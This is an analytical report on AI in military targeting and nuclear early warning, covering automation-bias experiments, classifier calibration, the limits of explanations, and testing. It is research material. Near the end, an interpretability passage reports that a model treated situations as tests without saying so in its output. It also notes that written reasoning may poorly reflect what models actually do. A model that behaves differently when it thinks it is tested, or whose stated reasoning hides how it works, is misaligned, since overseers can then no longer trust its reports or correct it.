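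The military may have had the correct information. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. Both explanations could be true if the target list still had an old entry for the building and someone had recorded its current use elsewhere. The failure would then lie mainly in the data and in a procedure that did not connect the two records.

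There is no public evidence that an AI model classified a school as a military site. Planners working by hand from the same list might also have bombed it, but they would probably have prepared fewer strikes in a day and had more time to notice the error. At Maven's pace, even a list with 99.5% of its entries correct would produce five wrong targets among the day's 1,000.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon project that Maven grew out of, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

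Palantir has since upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. This could catch an outdated entry if the system contains newer information, but not if nobody had entered that information or if the software misread it the same way twice. A planner looking at a recent photograph of the building would be a more independent check, though checking 1,000 targets this way would require many planners.

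### How far the cases apply to nuclear warning

In at least the ship case, a false AI assessment received human approval during a real operation, and several people acted on it. Such cases don't establish an error rate. Journalists hear about disasters and near-disasters, but hardly ever about a chatbot that correctly identified a cargo or an analyst who deleted a wrong answer. Nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports the US military produces, or how often analysts working without AI make comparable mistakes.

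The cases are also weak evidence of how nuclear warning crews would behave. Unlike an analyst who consults a chatbot, a warning crew trains together on one system and can call a radar site. Missile-warning software would also presumably go through more testing than a chatbot. But a missile-warning crew has only a few minutes, while officials had time to reread the report on the ship as the boarding party prepared.

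### From a wrong report to a nuclear crisis

The ship incident bears more directly on how a nuclear crisis might begin. If the boarding had gone ahead, the crew had resisted and someone had died, China would have known that the accusation was false but not that a chatbot had produced it. Its leaders could reasonably have concluded that the United States had invented a pretext. American commanders, still believing the report, would have seen China's denials as a cover-up. Either government might have put forces on alert, which the other would have read as preparation for war. Each would have thought an attack more likely, and so would have been more likely to believe a false missile alarm.

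No pledge on nuclear launch would have covered the report. Even the American, British and French promise on "informing" nuclear decisions would not have applied, because the analyst was informing a decision to board a ship. That promise would have covered the report only if it had later reached a president who was considering nuclear use, and by then the report would already have helped cause the crisis. This gap exists even where conventional and nuclear forces share no equipment. People made every decision in the ship incident, so a simple requirement for human control would have been met.

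The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI could create false confidence in the information behind nuclear decisions, and urges leaders to examine conventional platforms, sensors and intelligence as well as the nuclear command system. Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Feng that China and the United States could, without sharing algorithms or military models, set up ways to keep technical failures from becoming security crises. In a case like this one, though, Washington would first have to discover its mistake and then persuade Beijing that it was an error.

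## Experiments on automation bias in military tasks

Experimenters can measure how often people follow a machine's mistakes because they decide when the advice is wrong and record every answer. The ship, Lavender and Patriot cases cannot show how often this happens. In recent studies of soldiers and officer cadets, participants either followed wrong AI advice less often than critics of military AI tend to assume or preferred advice from a human. Participants in the one experiment set in a nuclear crisis showed strong automation bias, but most of them had no relevant expertise.

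| Participants | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 236 US Army cadets, 2025 | Is the aircraft friendly or hostile? | Switched to a wrong answer in about 8% of rounds with wrong AI advice |
| 702 young civilians in nine countries, 2022 | The same | About 18% |
| 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approve the strike? | Approved more readily on a human officer's intelligence than on a computer's |
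| 81 Australian officer cadets, 2024 | Shoot or hold fire? | AI labels, right or wrong, made no significant difference |
| 113 people, mostly without expertise | Launch a nuclear first strike? | 31% launched on wrong advice from an AI that had always been right, and 9% launched without AI |

### From the cockpit to the command post

Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. People with the computer missed more of the events it failed to point out than people who watched the instruments themselves (errors of omission). They also followed some of its wrong recommendations, even when accurate instruments in front of them showed otherwise (errors of commission). The distinction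 between these two kinds of error comes from this line of research.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, applied the idea of automation bias to urgent military decisions in 2004. She argued that people who already have a computer's answer tend not to look for evidence against it, and that time pressure makes this worse. For years afterwards, there was little data on military tasks. Most experiments were small, and many tested Americans, including pilots.

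### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues ran their experiment in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Cadets had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They first practiced five times with no time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. They then completed ten timed rounds, five easier and five harder, in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to decide and some of the features were partly or fully hidden.

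After most answers, the cadets received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their minds. The experimenters varied at random whether the advice was right, and also varied whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 people from an earlier survey that used the same task, choosing those who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

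Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, because in some harder rounds participants could not see enough to check the advice.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
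| Estimated rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 8.3% figures describe the same behavior with different denominators. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all counted rounds, including the roughly half in which the AI was right and this mistake was impossible. The 8.3% is an estimate for only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and background in AI. It is the better guide to what happens once a machine has made a mistake. The margin of error runs from 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and from 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

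Even the higher figures probably understate how persuasive the AI was. Kahn and colleagues describe counting rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals seem to include rounds in which a participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no right answer to give up. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of all rounds, which makes about 519 rounds with advice, almost exactly the number counted. If cadets' first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, where they got 77% right, they gave up a right answer about one time in ten when the AI contradicted it. On the same assumption, civilians, who got 52% right in practice, did so about one time in three.

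The same problem makes the 44% figure for rejecting correct advice hard to interpret. If the AI was right in half of the 516 rounds, cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those roughly 258 rounds, or 89%. But people who identify most aircraft correctly will usually have agreed with the AI already when it was right, and keeping an answer the AI supports does not reject its advice. The counts do not support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

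### What the cadets' lower rate can show

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training in military decisions and AI probably helped them, though they say they cannot prove it. The groups also took the survey at different times. The civilians took it in 2022, mostly before chatbots were in wide use, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. Their point about the task is reasonable, but three years of news about chatbots inventing facts could have made anyone more wary of a machine's advice.

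The cadets were also Americans, and 72% of them were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43% were men. The course director invited 529 cadets, but only 236 finished the survey, for a very small amount of course credit. Civilians who got 52% right in practice barely beat chance, so they had good reason to accept help. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but neither had a significant effect of its own. If knowledge of AI protected the cadets, participants who knew more about it should have made fewer of these mistakes, but there is no sign of this in the model's results.

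Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the source of the advice as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-placed trust, which it usually would be in real life. In the experiment, however, the source described as tested was right no more often than the untested one. An approval certificate could mislead a warning officer in the same way if it covers conditions unlike those of the current alarm.

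How often cadets changed their answers did not differ significantly between AI and human advice. Some of what the experiment counts as automation bias may therefore be a willingness to accept advice from anyone. Either tendency would pose a similar danger in a warning crew, but the remedies would differ, since teaching officers about machine learning would not make them more skeptical of a colleague.

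The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants could not revise their answers in rounds without advice, and the AI never omitted anything it should have reported. The 8.3% therefore does not show how often a crew would notice a launch that its software had discarded.

### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 civilian adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. They scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience, then measured how often people changed their answers after receiving the AI's advice.

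The chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. In their view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot have learned where it fails.

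The fall at the top of the curve is based on few people. On a scale from 0 to 1, three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, and only 25 of roughly 9,000 got both quiz questions about AI completely right. Switching also measures reliance rather than error, because the AI was right about half the time. Better evidence that knowledge helps comes from people who had done badly during practice. When they changed an answer on an algorithm's advice, the share of new answers that were right rose from about half to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

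Confidence also affected how often people switched their answers. Those who got every practice round right switched in 18% of later rounds with AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. How much the AI had been tested made a substantial difference only to people who already trusted AI a fair amount. Participants followed a well-tested human analyst more often than a well-tested algorithm, but preferred the algorithm when both were still in testing.

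### Soldiers deciding whether to fire

Identifying an aircraft in a survey has no consequences, and people might trust a machine less when their decision could kill someone. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested this with 2,015 Israeli military personnel in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a close replica of a real targeting system and asked participants in two experiments whether they would approve strikes. Participants approved more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from the computer, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Giving them more detail about the evidence closed the gap. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, and criticizes legal scholars for repeating the fear of rubber-stamping so often that it risks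 becoming accepted wisdom without proof.

The experiments are good evidence that these soldiers did not defer to a computer more than to a person, but much weaker evidence that they would have caught a wrong target. The experiments compare two sources of intelligence, so a soldier who approved every strike that either source recommended would show no automation bias by this measure. Preferring the human officer is algorithm aversion, in the strict sense, only if the computer was at least as reliable.

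The computer-security expert Schneier (2026) reprinted the study's abstract in *AI for Military Support*. A reader wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching, and pointed to the reports of officers approving Lavender's targets in 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. But the experiments and the reports could both be accurate, because a soldier who distrusts a computer when deciding alone may still approve its targets quickly if a commander has set a quota and accepted the error rate.

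*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an Australian experiment in which AI advice seemed to have no effect. In August and September 2024, 81 officer cadets each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, acting as the gunner of a remote weapon protecting soldiers on patrol. In each clip a stranger appeared carrying a weapon, a phone or a camera, and the cadet could shoot or hold fire. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of object-recognition software, and some labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels significantly changed how often cadets made the correct decision.

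In one set of clips, the published estimates imply that the cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger held a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the stranger held a camera, so they usually shot the unarmed person. Correct labels could have prevented many of these mistakes but apparently did not. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on their own eyes, partly because the instructions had warned them that labels could be wrong. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

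A missile-warning officer cannot check an AI's assessment directly, as someone can by looking at a stranger's hands. If people ignore AI mainly when they can see the answer for themselves, the Australian result offers little reassurance about nuclear warning.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

Of these experiments, one from an undergraduate thesis most closely resembles the situation Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983. The student put 113 people through five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had a minute and 45 seconds to read 25 early warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to strike first with nuclear weapons. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

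Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment, which they believed came from a language model trained on military data but which the student had written. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the assessment put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a preemptive strike.

| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in all four earlier crises | 31.4% |
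| AI that had made one glaring mistake earlier | 9.1% |

These percentages correspond to 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44, so the result depends on about eight extra launches. Most participants reported no significant relevant expertise. The thesis also included no group that received the same assessment from a human expert, so it cannot rule out that people would have followed a confident general just as often.

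The participants who launched were not necessarily foolish, because the AI had done well four times out of four. But four successes are weak evidence of reliability, since a system that is right 80% of the time would get four in a row right about 41% of the time. If four good forecasts could more than triple the share of people willing to start a nuclear war, several years of good forecasts might raise it further.

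The comparison with Petrov is limited because he was checking a report of missiles already in the air, while the participants were deciding whether to attack on a prediction. Their task was closer to what the KGB's RYAN program was meant to support. Experts at the SIPRI workshops doubted that a state would attack on a prediction, and the responses of eleven people in a survey do not refute them. The thesis is better evidence that people can give a machine's number more weight than indicators they have just read.

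Seeing the AI fail once brought launches down to the level of the group without AI. This is encouraging for training, but the final test used only a wrong warning, so it cannot show whether the earlier failure made people better at spotting mistakes or made them ignore the AI.

The student also ran the scenarios ten times per condition on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long outdated. Neither model launched in the fifth crisis without AI advice. With advice from the AI that had always been reliable, GPT-4 launched four times out of ten and GPT-3.5 nine times. Having one AI check another may therefore achieve little if the checker sees the other's conclusion first.

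### What senior officers say they trust

Most participants in these experiments were young or junior, unlike the people who brief a president. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many future generals and admirals. In October 2023, each officer read nine descriptions of a large war in which the Army used a new AI technology against a powerful enemy, and after each one rated how much they trusted the AI. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the AI's precision, purpose and autonomy, the rules governing its use, and the number of civilian deaths.

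Officers' average trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.59 for a system with moderate precision to 0.70 for one with the highest precision. They also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when it operated under international rules. Lushenko argues that the results contradict claims that military personnel defer to machines uncritically.

The survey results show that officers have sensible criteria for trust, but none of the officers received advice that might be wrong. Someone who trusts only precise systems can still accept a false alarm from one that is usually precise.

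The officers trusted AI more when a person kept some control over it. That is reasonable if the person can catch the AI's mistakes. If the control is only nominal, a general might trust an AI assessment because the warning crew approved it, even though the crew could not check it.

### What makes people rely on a machine too much

Reliable systems seem to produce more automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The thesis result is consistent with this, since one visible failure removed the effect. Both findings support Podvig's worry that operators of a better warning system will question it less. Neither can show whether the extra trust would cancel out the benefit of fewer false alarms.

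People probably also rely more on a machine when its output is harder to check. The Australian cadets could check a label by looking at the person on the screen, and the labels hardly influenced them. People in the simulated crisis had about four seconds for each of the 25 indicators, and many accepted the AI's summary. But the studies differed in many other ways, including the participants' training and the kind of decision, so the comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would give similar people the same wrong warning and vary only how long it takes to check.

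The evidence on time pressure is thin. Horowitz and Kahn found that people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined time pressure with hidden features, and either could explain the increase. Advice from a human analyst had a slightly larger effect in those rounds, about four points, which suggests that people who are struggling take help from any source. Doing so is often right, but it becomes dangerous when the conditions that make a judgment hard for the crew, such as jamming or unusual sunlight, also make it hard for the software.

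Some evidence supports training. The strongest comes from the thesis, because the student randomly assigned people to see the AI fail. The cadets' results at West Point may have other explanations. In Australia, every cadet was warned about wrong labels, so it is unknown how they would have behaved without the warning. The curve that Horowitz and Kahn found suggests that a little training could backfire. A short introductory course may make an officer comfortable enough with AI to trust it without teaching the officer how it fails. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it cannot show that a course would have this effect.

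Practice with AI failures therefore looks more useful than general lessons about AI, provided the exercises also include correct warnings that seem implausible. Otherwise officers could score perfectly by rejecting every warning. The retrained Patriot crews' errors in later tests suggest that even good training may not last or carry over to new situations.

Holding people accountable can also help, depending on what they are accountable for. In a follow-up published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students they would have to justify their performance. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds, but being accountable for something else, such as speed, did not have the same benefit. Dobos and colleagues describe an opposing pressure, which Cummings called moral buffering, in which people use a machine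 to distance themselves from a decision they might regret.

None of the military experiments varied what participants would be held accountable for. A warning officer who expects blame only for missing an attack has a reason to forward every alarm, even if the officer understands AI well. Expecting equal scrutiny for false alarms would give the officer a reason to check the data more carefully.

### Conditions nobody has tested

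No published experiment appears to have tested real missile-warning crews with an AI assessment. The crews' experience with one system could help them, but fatigue and the fear of being the person who missed an attack could make their judgment worse. Crews also work in teams, while Kahn and colleagues' participants each answered a survey alone, in about 12 minutes. Kahn and colleagues suggest team experiments on what happens when official procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants.

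Presidents and their closest advisers are even harder to study. There are very few of them, and a president would usually see the AI's conclusion only after officers had turned it into a briefing. An experiment on automation bias would have to include the briefing, because a leader, like the commanders in the ship case, might not know that software was involved.

The largest gap in these experiments concerns rare mistakes. The West Point experimenters made about half of the AI's advice wrong, and in the thesis the reliable AI failed once in five crises. A nuclear warning tool might work correctly for years before producing a convincing false alarm. The 8.3% figure from West Point could be far too low for an officer who has never seen the system fail. It could also be too high, because an officer would probably check the first attack warning of a career more carefully than a cadet checks the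 seventh aircraft in a survey.

A government could measure how often officers accept a false alarm by having them work with a simulated warning tool for a year and then giving each of them one false alarm. Each officer would provide only one useful result, because the experience would change how they treated the next alarm. If ten of 100 officers accepted the false alarm, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. The officers would also know that an exercise could not lead to war. Feeding false attacks into the live system without telling the crew would be more realistic, but it would deliberately recreate the NORAD false alarm of November 1979.

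## What operators can learn from a machine-learning warning in minutes

People seem to rely more on a machine when its output is hard to check. Warnings from a learned classifier, software trained to sort inputs into categories such as "missile launch" and "harmless", are especially hard to check. In the minute or two before a crew must report, an officer can look at the raw data, similar past cases and the software's record, but may never learn why the software raised this alarm. Adding an explanation to the screen does not seem to help much. Most recent experiments found that explanations did not make people better at rejecting wrong advice, and some found that people followed the advice more often. Testing can make up for much of this difficulty when the question is whether a hot spot is a missile, but less of it when the question is whether a nuclear attack is under way.

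### Why a learned classifier is hard to question

An engineer might write a rule that raises an alert when a hot spot stays above a set brightness for 20 seconds and moves like a rocket. The crew can see which conditions the spot met and by how much. If it barely moved, they have a specific reason to doubt the alert.

A learned classifier might instead take in 60 infrared images of 100 by 100 pixels each, which is 600,000 numbers. It multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers until a single number, *z*, is left. A last formula turns *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

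Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

If *z* is 3.5, the score is 97%. Training adjusts the weights, possibly millions of them, until the scores fit the examples. An engineer can print out every weight, but none of them has to correspond to a reason such as "the spot is moving too slowly".

A short list of reasons for an alarm may not exist. Suppose that deleting the first ten images leaves the score at 97%, and so does deleting the last ten, but deleting both sets cuts it to 40%. Neither set on its own is the reason for the alarm. Programs that explain the score have to simplify this, and they do it in different ways. They often give conflicting explanations of the same output, as Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) note in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*.

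### One alert at minute three

Suppose a screen shows "ballistic missile launch, 97%" at minute three, and the officer has a minute left to report. A trained officer who checks the raw infrared data can see within seconds that something is wrong if the heat source is bright and has not moved. But the tool would be most valuable for launches too faint for people to spot, and the raw data would then look like noise whether or not the tool was right.

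The screen could also show the five most similar past detections and what each turned out to be. If four of them were sunlight on high clouds, the officer would have a reason to doubt the warning without needing to understand the model's weights. Some evidence supports this approach. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two earlier tests in which non-experts received an AI's advice with either similar examples or highlights of the features that mattered most. Only the examples improved overall performance. However, the software also selects the similar cases, so it could retrieve the wrong ones. If all five matches were test launches, the officer would learn that the object was probably a missile but not whether it was part of an attack.

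### What 97% means

A classifier is *calibrated* if its scores match how often it is right. Of 1,000 alerts it scores at 97%, about 970 should be real. Weather forecasters are calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when they gave a 70% chance of rain.

Suppose developers trained and tested the tool on clips, half of them simulated attacks and half recordings of harmless events. A score of 97% might be perfectly calibrated on those clips, meaning that 97 of every 100 clips with that score showed attacks. Real attacks make up far less than half of all events, so the score would greatly overstate the chance of an attack even if every simulated clip were realistic.

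The clips may not be realistic either. If the collection left out burning gas wells, for example, harmless events might produce such scores ten times as often in real life as in the recordings. Even in a collection that was half attacks, there would then be 30 harmless clips with such scores for every 97 attacks, and the officer would still see 97% when the correct score was 76%.

It matters a great deal what the label on the screen refers to. Developers can check a score for "ballistic missile launch" against real launches, but they could check a score for "nuclear attack" only against simulations. An officer in a hurry might easily mistake the first score for the second.

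Even a score based on real launches is an average across conditions. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 alerts came in ordinary conditions and 99% of those were real. The other 100 came near an equinox, when sunlight is more likely to reach the sensors, and 79% of those were real. The total is still 970 real alerts, so the tool is calibrated overall, but an officer who sees the score near an equinox should read it as 79%. Developers could calibrate the tool separately for each condition if they had enough cases. With only 30 equinox alerts, 29 of them real, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to almost 100%.

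An honest estimate of uncertainty is still worth showing to operators. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers in which people made better decisions when they learned how uncertain a prediction was.

### Unfamiliar inputs and deception

Machine-learning systems tend to fail in conditions that differ from those in their training data. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of models that predicted shopping and traffic well until the pandemic changed people's habits in 2020. Similarly, a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston might do badly in Germany or Russia. The paper warns that operators cannot always tell when a system's performance has dropped.

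Operators may be unable to tell from the score that an input is unlike anything in the training data. A classifier with two categories has to divide 100% between them, so a burning oil depot must count as either a missile or background even if the training data contained no such fire. The score can even rise as inputs become less like the training data. In a very simple classifier, *z*, the number converted into the score, might be proportional to brightness. A fire twice as bright as a typical missile would then raise *z* from 3.5 to 7 and the score from 97% to 99.9%.

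Developers can add a separate check that measures how far an input lies from the training data. This would help with the burning depot. But a real mass attack would also be unlike anything the satellites have recorded, so it would trigger the same "unfamiliar input" message unless the simulations were accurate. An officer who took the message to mean a false alarm might dismiss a real attack. A better reading is that the score means little and the crew needs other evidence, such as a radar track.

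Deliberate deception is a harder problem, because a calibration record describes cases in which nobody was trying to fool the software. Even if the tool's 97% scores are right 97% of the time in peacetime, an adversary could look for what causes the other 3% of errors and recreate it on purpose. The adversary might want to make a launch look harmless or wear crews out with false alarms. Researchers have known for over a decade that changes too small for a person to notice can reverse an image classifier's answer. Fooling a satellite's sensor is much harder than editing a digital picture, and an adversary who could not test the classifier would have to guess its weaknesses. Radar is still a good defense, as long as the same model does not interpret both the radar and satellite data.

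### Experiments on explanations

Showing an explanation next to the score may not solve these problems. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in total. They conclude that explanations may make users more willing to accept a system, but often don't make their decisions more accurate or reduce automation bias. In one experiment, radiologists examined mammograms with heatmaps that marked the areas behind an AI's suggestion. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they encouraged over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the marked areas and neglected the rest.

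Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong AI advice. In another mammogram study, such advice cut the accuracy of very experienced radiologists from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced ones from 80% to 20%.

Romeo and Conti excluded conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their research on explanations, and compared very different tasks. But newer experiments have mostly produced similar results.

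Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used-car prices were reasonable. The AI model GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs and specifications together and was right about 75% of them. Everyone saw this combined answer. Some participants also saw a written explanation, some saw the AI's separate answers from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, and some saw both.

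| What the researchers added | Followed right advice (without, with) | Rejected wrong advice (without, with) |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanations | 69.9%, 74.6% | 40.0%, 37.7% |
| Separate answers, all cars | 69.8%, 74.7% | 41.9%, 35.8% |
| Separate answers, cars on which they agreed | 70.8%, 80.0% | 37.5%, 25.0% |
| Separate answers, cars on which they disagreed | 68.8%, 69.4% | 46.2%, 46.7% |

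The written explanations made participants about three percentage points more accurate overall, because the AI was usually right and they followed it more often. They also rejected wrong advice slightly less often, but that difference could be due to chance. A missile-warning tool might be right less often. On these estimates, explanations would make people less accurate if fewer than about a third of the AI's answers were right. For separate answers, the threshold is about 55%. In the earlier example of calm times, only 9% of alarms were real.

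The result for separate answers is the most troubling one for missile warning, because showing each sensor's assessment separately seems like an obvious remedy for fusion software that hides disagreement. Participants treated agreement as confirmation, even though both answers came from the same model and the researchers had chosen cars for which agreement was unrelated to accuracy. When the answers conflicted, showing the conflict changed almost nothing.

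The experiment suggests that officers need to know whether two assessments share software, and need to practice responding when assessments conflict. It does not justify hiding the separate assessments, because participants did not know that agreement was uninformative, and agreement between truly independent sensors is strong evidence. The officers who saw conflicting data in 1979 and 1980 used it, but they knew which data came directly from the sensors.

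Marusich, of the US Army Research Laboratory, and colleagues tested how persuasive an AI's explanation should be. They had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, but no style improved accuracy. A later analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance came when the AI was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, and a crew with one minute would not have time to spare.

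Explanations can change how people feel about an AI's answer without improving their decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of answers right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, yet the explanation made them more confident. Warning crews report a level of confidence, so a similar effect would raise the confidence reported in the president's briefing. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who received explanations found them helpful but followed wrong advice about as often as those who received none.

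### When an explanation helps

Some studies have found that explanations help. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which explanations of cause and effect helped people notice that an AI was unreliable when it was wrong. Mishra and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, suggest that an explanation helps when people can use it to check the answer. An officer can compare "the source moved 40 miles in 30 seconds" with the raw track, but "the heat profile is consistent with a launch" only repeats the conclusion.

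Romeo and Conti are more hopeful about making people do some checking themselves. In one experiment they reviewed, participants had to ask for the AI's advice, wait for it, or make their own decision first. These requirements reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, although participants disliked them. A warning crew could record a judgment from the raw data before seeing the score. That would take some of the crew's few minutes, and it would work only if the raw data were clear enough to judge. The crew might also reject a correct score, because other studies in the review found that people who decide first may cling to their own answer when the AI is right.

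None of these experiments involved missile-warning crews, and most participants in the newer ones were amateurs judging cars, students or incomes. Trained officers who know their sensors might benefit more from an explanation, but the radiologists' results are a reason not to assume so.

### What interpretability research can offer

Researchers in *interpretability* study what happens inside a model, so in principle they could find the real causes of an alarm. But two leading teams have recently turned away from trying to explain whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favors work that could improve safety within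 about 18 months.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more successful methods for translating a model's internal activity into text. It uses two copies of a language model. The first turns the numbers inside the original model into a written description, and the second tries to recreate those numbers from the description alone. Training both copies brings the recreated numbers close to the originals, so the description has to carry much of the same information. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed signs that the model was treating some situations as tests without mentioning it in its output.

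According to Lindsey, Anthropic now uses such tools in the monitors it runs on its models, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Lindsey also worries that a model's written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what it does. The recent model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps. If a warning tool used a language model to write the reasons for an alert, those reasons might have little to do with how the tool reached its score.

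Cammarata is more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers had long struggled with neurons, the individual units of a network, that seemed to do unrelated jobs, such as responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata found that almost no neurons in the last layer of an older image model were easy to understand, but in newer designs 99% to 100% were. Cammarata calls the broader argument a working hypothesis. Still, this may be the most relevant of these findings for early warning, because software that classifies heat signatures probably has more in common with an image model than with a chatbot.

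An officer who knew what each neuron responds to still could not tell from that, within a minute, whether a particular alarm was false. Interpretability could help more before a tool enters service. If engineers discovered that a classifier relied partly on the bright edges of clouds, they could test it on thousands of clouds and retrain it.

### Whether testing can replace explanation

Operators already trust many instruments they cannot explain. A warning officer can rely on a radar track without understanding how the radar processes its signals, because engineers have tested the radar and years of use have shown how it fails. A defender of machine-learning warning tools could therefore argue that officers need a known error rate more than they need explanations. The experiments give this argument some support, since explanations seldom helped people catch mistakes. Probasco and colleagues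 likewise want developers to define what a system is for, test it under varied conditions and tell users where it performs badly.

The argument works well for detecting launches. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles per shift, a rate at which satellites might record 10,000 launches in about a year. If a classifier missed none of them, its true miss rate for launches of that kind would probably be below 3 in 10,000. An officer would then gain little from also seeing a list of the classifier's reasons.

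A low false-alarm rate takes longer to prove. To show that false alarms occur less than once in 100,000 hours, developers would need about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without one. They could collect those hours sooner by replaying old recordings from several satellites, but the result would apply only to the conditions in those recordings.

The comparison with radars and altimeters also overlooks that their failures are easier to predict. Engineers understand an altimeter well enough to predict that ice over its air inlet will cause a false reading, and they can test for it. With a learned classifier, they mostly have to find failures by trying one input after another, and a retrained version may fail on inputs the old one handled correctly. An explanation would therefore help the people who design the tests, even if the officer on duty does not need one.

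Testing is weakest for nuclear attacks, the most important events to detect, because developers can only simulate them. A warning tool that detects 99.9% of simulated attacks might detect 99% of real ones or 60%, and more simulations built on the same assumptions would not show which. Large conventional barrages, such as the nearly 200 ballistic missiles Iran fired at Israel in October 2024, provide real data on many launches at once. But an attack on North America would involve longer-range missiles and perhaps an attempt to blind the sensors.

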